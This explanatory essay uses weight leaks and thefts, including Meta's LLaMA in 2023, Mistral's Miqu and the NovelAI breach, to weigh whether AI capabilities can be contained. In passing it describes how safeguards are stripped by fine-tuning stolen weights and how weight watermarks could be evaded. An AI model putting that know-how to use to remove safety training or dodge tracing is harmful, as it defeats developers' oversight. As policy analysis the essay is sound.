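# Leaked and stolen model weights as evidence on whether AI capabilities can be contained

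## What are model weights, and what would it mean to contain them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and a short program to do the arithmetic can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's help or knowledge. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the file private and sell access to the model's answers, partly to protect their investment and partly because some abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping with biological weapons, may be too dangerous to release.

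Past incidents provide evidence on whether model weights can be kept private. Weights have leaked, most famously those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Intruders and insiders have taken other things from AI firms, and people have used models they had no right to use. What these incidents show about containing AI depends on what got out and what containment is meant to achieve.

### What the file contains

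A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of the user's text into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a large table of weights, and repeats this with new tables through dozens of layers until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Before training, the weights are mostly random, and so is the text the model produces. Training runs trillions of tokens of example text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct next token more likely. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model transforms inputs into outputs.

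A model's weights are distinct from its source code, training data and outputs. The code sets out the architecture (the number, size and order of the layers) and is short. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, points out that an engineer could carry an architecture out of the building in their head. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Users of a closed model see only its outputs. A competitor can collect these outputs in bulk and train another model on them, a process called distillation, which copies some of the original model's abilities without taking its weights.

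Model weights contain very little of the know-how that went into training them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes that know-how as scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people, with some of it brief enough to pass on in a conversation. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a thief could work out the architecture from the file but would learn almost nothing else about how the developer made the model or how to make the next one. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that is itself good at AI research, since the thief could use it to help work out how to make the next one.

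### Why one copy is enough

According to RAND, someone who has copied a model's weights needs only two other things to use them: the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This gap makes the weights worth stealing, and even one stolen copy matters because further copies cost almost nothing to make.

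Whoever holds a copy of the weights also controls the safeguards. Some of a closed model's protections are separate from the weights, including filters that screen questions and answers and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts, so a copy lacks them. The rest are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo this. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in its report on models with widely available weights that an adversary can remove safeguards by fine-tuning (continuing the training on a small set of new examples) and then distribute the altered model freely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the same sequence for stolen weights. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch.

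Users also get around the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and NTIA mentions that some have weakened safeguards by fine-tuning through the developer's own service. But the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, fix the weakness and cut off the user's access.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one kind of safeguard that stays with the weights when they are stolen. The model never learns the material, so a thief has to teach it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The report adds that nobody can yet reliably test how well any of these protections would withstand a real attacker.

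Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. It does not stop a motivated user if anyone has kept a copy. NTIA observes that takedowns are more effective for very large models, because running them usually requires renting space in a commercial data centre.

### How large is the file?

The size follows from two numbers:

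size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. Stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 130 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up about 33 GB.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
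|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Published files fit the rule well. Intel's *What Are the Space Requirements for Large Language Model (LLM)?* lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at 1,342 GB in 16-bit form, exactly two bytes per parameter. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, gives its size as 1.03 terabytes (1,030 GB), about one byte per parameter. He gives the size of its successor, K2 Thinking, which uses 4-bit weights, as 594 GB. That is more than the theoretical 500 GB because Moonshot kept parts of the network at higher precision. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* reports that Moonshot also simulated the low precision during fine-tuning so that the model could adjust to it,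 and that the smaller version produces text about twice as fast.

None of these files is hard to move. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes have, carries 130 GB in about 17 minutes, 500 GB in a little over an hour and 2,000 GB in about four and a half hours. Each file also fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND nonetheless considers their size an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a guarded network are easier to notice or block than a few pages of code. That seems right for a developer that measures how much data leaves its servers, but it doesn't help against a recipient who has a legitimate copy at home.

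Running a model takes more hardware than storing it, because the weights have to fit in fast memory. In 2023 the smaller LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, could already run on a laptop. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* is a first-hand account of doing this with llama.cpp, a free program by Georgi Gerganov. K2 Thinking needs something like a server with eight specialised AI chips of 80 GB each, which a small company can rent but most hobbyists won't. So fewer people will run a leaked frontier model than a leaked small one, at least at first.

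### Who holds copies?

Developers have the weights of their own models, but they are rarely the only ones, because most AI companies run their models at least partly in other firms' data centres. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models beyond itself and its partner Microsoft. Even that arrangement, which is restrictive by industry standards, gave two companies access to the weights.

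Serving a model to the public multiplies the copies further. With one working copy per server, a service with a thousand servers has a thousand copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that training tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while inference, the everyday running of the finished model, spreads over rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The file also stays the same through millions of requests. But RAND considers weights easier to protect than architectures or data, because few people need to read them in full and a developer can let its staff use the model through interfaces that do not permit copying.

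Some developers also deliberately give the file to outsiders. Approved researchers may receive it for study, and early customers may receive it to run on their own premises. The number of these recipients depends on the form of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, and most of the examples below come from theirs.

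| Form of release | What outsiders get | Who holds the file | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Developer and its data-centre partners | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use through one app or website | The same | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Gated release | The file, on conditions, after approval | The same, plus approved recipients | LLaMA in 2023 |
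| Open-weight | The file | Anyone | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 |
| Open weights, data and code | The file and the means to reproduce it | Anyone | BLOOM, with some limits on use |

An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Developers can release a model to a small group first and widen access as they learn what goes wrong. Gated release is harder to classify because it is formally a restriction, but once the file is on a recipient's computer, the restriction depends on that person keeping a promise.

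### Leak, theft and unauthorised access

A *leak* happens when someone who was allowed to hold the weights publishes them or passes them on. *Weight theft* happens when someone who was never allowed to hold the weights copies them, or when an insider copies them for an outside party. *Unauthorised access* happens when people use a model without permission, perhaps with a stolen password, but without copying the weights.

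The law does not always make these distinctions. SB 53 groups unauthorised access to weights, their modification and their removal as one category of "critical safety incident", and only if death or bodily injury results. A spy who copied a leading model without hurting anyone would not trigger that clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, has the same wording. An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's site, grouped theft, accidental release, unauthorised access and "escape" of the weights together. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, lists unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft separately, but asks for security against all of them under one commitment.

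A broad category may be harmless in a statute, but a tally of incidents that mixed different kinds of events would support almost any conclusion. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. Bengio and colleagues wrote that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. These statements can both be true because the first is about leaks and the second is about confirmed thefts.

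Leaks, thefts and unauthorised access also have different causes, remedies and consequences. A leak happens when a recipient breaks the developer's trust, and the developer can respond by having fewer recipients or marking each one's copy. Theft happens when the developer's security fails. Unauthorised access usually depends on accounts and passwords, so the developer can end it by shutting the account, but cannot stop the use of a copied file this way. Anyone can get a file that is on a public network, whereas a government that stole one would have good reason to keep quiet because, as Banerjee notes, exposure would harm it diplomatically. Even a hundred leaks from research programmes would therefore be weak evidence about whether a well-guarded company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

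### Three goals of containment

"Containment" can name at least three ambitions, and the same incident can wreck one of them and barely touch another.

The most demanding form of containment is keeping a capability from everyone outside the developer for good. It fails if a single copy of the weights becomes public. It also fails if a rival independently builds an equally capable model, which even perfect security for the weights would not prevent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates policies that track the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed capability becomes harder to contain every year.

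A narrower goal is to keep a capability from particular actors, such as terrorists, criminals or a rival state. Whether this succeeds depends on who obtains a copy of the weights. If a government steals a model and keeps it secret, a policy aimed at that government has failed, but one aimed at criminal gangs may still be working. Publishing the weights defeats both policies, except against actors who cannot afford the hardware to run the model.

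The most modest aim of containment is delay. An early leak shortens the delay without making it worthless. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare. Estimates of its current length vary. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests, while Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, put the gap at a few months at most. Consistent with this aim, the European code does not require developers to apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one already free to download.

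These goals reflect two broader strategies. Nonproliferation aims to lower risk by limiting how many people have a dangerous capability, for example by guarding weights and restricting the sale of advanced chips. Resilience tries to reduce the harm that results, however far the capability has spread, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing vulnerable software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this second strategy adaptation.

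## How did Meta's LLaMA leak in 2023, and what followed?

Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights, but they leaked about a week after release. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers had the resources to train or run large language models, so few could study their flaws. Academics, government and civil-society bodies and industry laboratories could apply for the weights. Meta decided each application individually and allowed only noncommercial use, a condition it imposed partly to "prevent misuse".

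### From the application form to 4chan

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traces the leak to a user called llamanon, who posted a torrent link on the anonymous message board 4chan on Thursday 2 March. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of the file to others, so nobody has to host it centrally. Someone then filed a pull request (a proposed edit) on LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, suggesting that Meta "save bandwidth" by distributing the model through the torrent. The request included the link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it.

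The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version, told The Verge that the leaked files matched it. Meta did not deny the leak and conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn, told The Verge about downloading the torrent. Presser saw that it would take more than 16 hours and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. One of them contained a working link to Meta's servers, which Meta had issued to the leaker personally and which the leaker had apparently included by accident. Presser used it to download all four models, 235 GB in total, in about 19 minutes.

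Presser published a script that used the link, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. The log on the script's project page, shawwn's *llama-dl*, records the closure at 2:43 in the morning. By 3:58, 75 minutes later, Presser had copied everything to a storage service that charged nothing for downloads, and the script worked again. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people got the model this way.

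The stray link is the best evidence about the source. Meta sent such links to approved applicants, so the leaker was probably one of them, which makes this a leak and not a theft. Presser thought Meta could identify the person by checking its records for the link. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. The leaker's motive is unknown, but Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, suggested that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard models, and that many are also annoyed at missing out on a new toy.

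### Why the takedowns did not recall the file

On 6 March Meta began asking hosting sites to remove the weights, starting with Hugging Face, which complied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice in which Meta called one upload an "unauthorized distribution" of its property. In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) named Presser's project and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, a total of 403 repositories.

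However, Presser's project contained a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. Removing the project did not affect the torrent, which had no central host that Meta could send a notice to. Presser had written in early March that the torrent "isn't going anywhere".

The notices and the licence restrained people who cared about following the rules. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said this left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

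### How good was the model, and who could run it?

LLaMA's performance was close to that of the previous year's closed models. Meta's paper, *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. It rated the largest version as competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, two of the strongest models from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the largest version beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set, Chinchilla on all but one and PaLM on all but two. LLaMA was at the frontier only briefly, if at all, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March.

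The first people to try LLaMA were unimpressed. Presser traced much of the problem to Meta's text-generation program. Its default settings made the choice of each next word too random, and nothing discouraged the model from repeating itself. After he changed these settings, he judged the output close to GPT-3's. LLaMA also lacked the extra training that makes a chatbot answer questions, so a user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type the beginning of one and let the model continue.

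Hardware was a more serious obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own machines able to run the largest version at all. Running it usually took a server with eight A100s, which are specialised AI chips. Quantisation quickly lowered the requirement:

- By 5 March a user had run the 65-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter on one rented A100, for about $1.50 an hour, as a later version of shawwn's *llama-dl* records.
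- The smallest model at first needed nearly 30 GB of graphics memory. Over the first weekend, Analytics India Magazine reported, users got it running on a single consumer graphics card, and one ran it on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second.
- Willison got the smallest model onto a laptop on 11 March, once 4-bit quantisation had cut its file from about 13 GB to 4 GB.
- A day later another programmer had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, according to Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*.

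In about ten days, the hardware needed to run the smallest LLaMA model fell from a high-end graphics card to a cheap hobby board, with no involvement from Meta. Any estimate of the leak's danger based on the hardware needed on the first day would have been far too low. Most home computers still could not run the largest model.

### What people built with it

Presser predicted on 6 March that a research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or two. Researchers at Stanford University announced such a model, Alpaca, a week later. It was a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers paid for access to an OpenAI model, used it to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and trained LLaMA on them. They put the total cost below $600, most of it for the examples. This method, called distillation, was cheap because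 Meta had already paid to train the original model.

Stanford's Alpaca and the chatbot BasedGPT could both have existed without the leak. Stanford was an approved recipient of LLaMA, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, although Alpaca is often counted among the leak's consequences. The Stanford team also held back Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta. 4chan user Alfredo Ortega built BasedGPT on the 13-billion-parameter model, and other users prompted it into producing hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

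The leak's larger effect was to let more people work on the model. Stanford's method was of little use without the original weights, which anyone could now get. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* describes programmers immediately modifying the model, speeding up its training and shrinking it to fit on a laptop. Willison expected LLaMA itself to be a dead end because of its licence, and thought its main effect would be to prove that a capable language model could run on consumer hardware. People were already racing to build a fully open one.

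### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the US senators who led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They accepted that open models can help research and competition, but they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and they accused it of releasing the model with "seemingly minimal protections". In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone's son begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

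They asked several of the right questions for judging the leak, including how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API, or a restricted environment on its own servers, instead of distributing the weights. They wanted answers by 15 June.

Meta does not seem to have published a reply to the Senate letter about the leak. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, which reported in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach" at a staff meeting that week. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) had already reported in March that Meta would not abandon its open research.

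On 18 July, the release date in its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), Meta offered the public the weights of Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and permitted many commercial uses. Biderman had feared that the leak would make companies less willing to share models with researchers. Meta became more open instead, though nobody outside the company can say whether the leak caused this or Meta had already planned it.

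Congress did not stop Meta from making LLaMA's successor available to download. At a Senate hearing a week after that release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for careful evaluation of future open models before their release, according to *Blumenthal questions Anthropic CEO and academic leaders*, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal.

### Did the predicted harms arrive?

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote in a post quoted by The Verge, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Phishing uses deceptive messages to extract passwords or money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each wide release was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability. In June, Siegel (2023) warned in *'RedPilled AI'* of online radicalisation on 4chan.

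Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical, and published their reasons in AI as Normal Technology within days of the leak. Slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been free to download for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use beyond a research study. They argued that a spammer's difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam, and that writing the messages was never the hard part of spam or disinformation. They had supported this with a paper claiming that scammers write implausible emails on purpose to filter out sceptical readers, but withdrew that support after a researcher with years of fieldwork in Nigeria told them it did not match what scammers there do. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that paper, but it is weaker for long, personalised conversations with a victim, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered the biggest threat from language models.

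They also proposed a test: if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, people should lower their estimate of the risk. Three months later Blumenthal and Hawley, who had good reason to look for serious cases, listed two uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model, which suggests they had no example of it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He also ran a company that was building open models, so he had a stake in whether people saw them as dangerous.

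On this evidence, the prediction of an immediate wave of spam was wrong. But three months is a short time, and successful scammers don't disclose which software they used to write their messages. AI-assisted fraud has since become a real problem. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that scams using AI-generated content are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or damaging they are.

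None of this later harm can be attributed to the leak, because scammers could also use ChatGPT, which criminals were already misusing before the senators wrote, or any of several open models. By early June the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered better than LLaMA. He concluded that withholding LLaMA "wouldn't have made much difference" to the spread of language models. Meta released Llama 2 in July. For about three months, therefore, the leaked weights gave the public something it could not get elsewhere, and any harm specific to the leak should have begun in that period.

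Manning's conclusion may go too far, because the leak could have sped up what came after it, although there is no way to test this. Tools such as llama.cpp were developed for LLaMA and then worked with other models, and the excitement may have encouraged other developers to publish their own models.

### Was the gate bound to fail?

Narayanan and Kapoor thought a leak was very likely from the start, because thousands of people had access and it took only one of them. The arithmetic supports them. If each of *n* recipients leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

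chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one recipient in a thousand would leak the model, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 95% with 3,000. These figures are only illustrations, and Meta has not published the true number of recipients, but even a very trustworthy group of thousands is likely to include a leaker.

The same formula is also consistent with Meta having barely tried to prevent a leak. A developer can lower *p* by vetting people more carefully, marking each copy and punishing leakers. If only one recipient in 10,000 would leak, the risk with 3,000 recipients falls to 26%. There is little sign that Meta took these steps. The leaker's personal link worked for anyone who had it, even after the torrent appeared. The leaked weights matched the official ones, which suggests that Meta had not marked each recipient's copy individually. Several days after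 the leak, Analytics India Magazine could see no action against the leaker. Meta also gave out the full weights when an API would have been enough for many studies, though Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some research requires the weights.

Meta's earlier releases are another reason to doubt that gated models always leak. The company told Vice that it had shared previous large models with researchers in the same way, yet Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. LLaMA may have been different because it performed well and was small enough to run at home, so more people wanted it.

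Carelessness explains the speed of the leak better than the size of the group does. Better controls would still probably have delayed a leak rather than prevented it, because thousands of people received the file and hobbyists badly wanted it. Meta also had little reason to add such controls if it was prepared to publish a better model five months later. The LLaMA leak is therefore good evidence against sending valuable weights to thousands of people who have only filled in a form and accepted a licence. It is much weaker evidence about a developer that gives marked copies to a few partners, which is closer to how Mistral's Miqu leaked the following year.

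## What do Mistral's Miqu and the other leaks have in common?

Miqu leaked from a much smaller group of recipients than LLaMA did. Mistral, a Paris company that publishes some of its models and sells access to others, had given the weights to early customers. An employee of one of those customers put the file online in January 2024.

### A customer's copy on Hugging Face

VentureBeat reported that a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face on or about 28 January. Someone, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan that day. The uploader did not say who had made the model, but wrote on its page that it took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at the bank JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

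Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked Miqu deliberately. This was reasonable, because seven weeks earlier the company had released its open-weight model Mixtral by tweeting a link to an 87 GB torrent with no explanation. It published a description three days later, and Willison called the unexplained link a marketing trick that Mistral had used before. Others guessed that an employee or a customer had leaked Miqu without permission.

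Miqu attracted attention because it performed well in early tests. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral in most of them and beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest closed model, in some. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue. Enthusiasts ran these tests within a few days, and a high score on one narrow benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. Miqu was probably about as good as Mistral Medium, which was slightly worse than the best models of the time.

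Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leaked model's origin on 31 January. In a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called the file a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole computing cluster. It finished the main phase of training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The leaked model was therefore about four months old, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since.

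Because Mistral had started from Llama 2, which anyone could already download, the leak gave the public only Mistral's additional training. That training clearly mattered, given the test results, but Mistral lost much less than it would have if the leaked model had been one it trained from scratch.

Mensch said the model was for "a few selected customers" but also that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", which is hard to reconcile. He had a reason to make the leak sound minor, so "quite openly" may be an exaggeration. But even a few customers can include many people. Suppose a developer gives weights to ten companies and 50 people at each can copy the file. If one person in a thousand would leak it, the formula applied to LLaMA above gives a 39% chance of at least one leak. For ten individuals, the chance would be 1%. The risk depends on how many people can copy the file, and the developer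 may not know that number once a customer has it.

### Why Mistral left the file up

Mistral did not try to get the model back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and The Decoder found no sign that the company planned to have the file removed.

Some users wanted Hugging Face to act anyway. One opened a discussion on the model's page, *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving the file up would set a precedent that made companies less willing to publish models there. Most replies were hostile. One user claimed to be sharing the file by torrent already, and another promised to upload it again if it disappeared. A third argued that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak, although nobody outside Meta can know that. Another user, 152334H, had converted the file to a higher-precision format. BarraHome filed a separate complaint about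 that copy in *Ethical issue(s)*, calling the model stolen, but closed it the same day.

Mistral probably lost little by not seeking a takedown. The model was old, and the leak was good publicity, since journalists were soon asking whether the company's next model would match GPT-4. A takedown would almost certainly have failed too. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. WizardLM 2 was not a leak, because Microsoft released it on purpose, but Microsoft could not recall it, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA.

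### What the watermark could do

A watermark in model weights is a hidden feature that lets the developer recognise a copy. Developers commonly add one either by changing many of the weights very slightly, in a pattern only they know, or by training the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret prompt. The developer needs the file to check for the first kind, but can check for the second just by sending the model the secret prompt. If each recipient's copy has a different mark, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked.

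Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether each customer had a different one. Within three days of the upload, the company knew that the leaker worked for a customer, as one would expect if each copy had its own mark. But the customer might have admitted the leak, or Mistral might have sent that version to only one company. Users had worked out that Mistral was the likely developer without relying on a watermark.

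The watermark did not prevent the leak, and it could not have done so directly, because a marked file is as easy to copy as an unmarked one. It can only change what a would-be leaker expects to happen afterwards. Roughly, someone who is weighing up a leak will hold back if

chance of being identified × cost of being identified > benefit of leaking

A secret watermark doesn't change a leaker's estimate of the chance of being caught. To deter anyone, the developer has to tell recipients that their copies are marked, which also gives them a reason to try to remove the mark. They might fine-tune the model or add small random changes to the weights, and two recipients with different marks could compare their files to find them. Whether these methods work depends on the watermark. It is not publicly known whether the employee who leaked Miqu knew about Mistral's watermark.

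The penalty for leaking looks small in this case. Mensch's public comments were good-humoured, and any consequences for the employee or the customer remained private, so the next person with a marked copy had little reason to worry. Mistral could have publicly punished the customer, which had a contract and a reputation to lose. This leverage is the main advantage of giving marked copies to companies instead of thousands of individual applicants. A company that expects to be punished for a leak has a reason to limit which employees can copy the file. If all its employees use the same copy, however, the mark may identify only the company.

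Watermarks don't help against a thief who keeps the model private. If a government ran stolen weights on its own machines, the developer could not inspect the file or query the model.

### Earlier cases: Stable Diffusion and NovelAI

Image models got out before language models did. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand researchers had received the model the previous week and that Stability expected to release it publicly within weeks. It also noted that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

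AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release, and that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The entry gives the date as 17 August, and Stability published the weights on 22 August, so the leak gave the public access about five days early. The fakes harmed real people, but the same users could have made them the following week. The entry relies on a single news article and does not identify the leaker, which makes this case less certain than LLaMA or Miqu. A leak is still plausible, because the model had a thousand recipients and its public release was so close.

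The NovelAI leak was different because nobody outside the company was supposed to have the file. Anlatan, a US company, runs NovelAI as a subscription service for writing and illustrating stories. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion that Anlatan had trained further on anime-style pictures. Three days later the company suffered a data breach, and its source code appeared online.

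Anlatan's legal notices are the best evidence that the weights got out as well. On 12 November it complained to Google that shared notebooks (web pages that let visitors run code on Google's computers) were distributing "leaked checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. A user copied these notices into a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, along with record numbers from a public archive of takedown requests. The user's other claims are unreliable, but Anlatan's later notice to GitHub supports this one. GitHub (2022) published that notice on 30 November. In it, Anlatan accused a GitHub user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. That user's project linked to the leaked software and included some of Anlatan's server code, which Anlatan said came from a private repository the user had no permission to access.

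The GitHub notice listed 23 further copies of the project. Their names included "lowvram", which suggests they were for people whose graphics cards had little memory. Hugging Face's public record of takedown requests, *takedown-notices*, includes one about NovelAI dated 22 November. So nearly two months after the breach, Anlatan was still trying to get its model removed from three companies' services.

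This was a theft by the definitions used here, so it counts against the statement by Bengio and colleagues that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Their statement may still be right about large general-purpose models, the main subject of their report. It could also be right on a strict reading, because Anlatan's notices describe what people distributed and not how an intruder obtained it. But anyone who concludes from it that no AI company has ever lost its weights in a break-in is probably mistaken.

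The theft was a commercial loss more than a failure to contain a dangerous capability, because anyone could already download the original Stable Diffusion and train it further. The thief took the results of Anlatan's additional training, just as Miqu's leaker took the results of Mistral's.

### Rumours and false alarms

Two other leaks are often mentioned but poorly documented. People online claimed to have early copies of SDXL 0.9, a successor to Stable Diffusion, and of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Stability AI was giving SDXL 0.9 to researchers who applied with an academic email address and planned to publish version 1.0 in mid-July 2023. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranked it second of the 67 models that the research organisation was tracking at the time. If that leak was real, the model was stronger relative to its rivals than any in a confirmed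 leak, but it was free to download shortly afterwards. The comparison below excludes both cases.

The claims from 2025 and 2026 are weaker still. In August 2025 a page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appeared on Hugging Face before the model was announced, and skadamat shared the news on Hacker News in *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*. Commenters objected that OpenAI had uploaded its own model, and some thought it had done so deliberately. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accompanied the official release on 5 August. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the model performed almost as well as its closed model o4-mini, so early copies would have been worth having, but only for the few days before the release.

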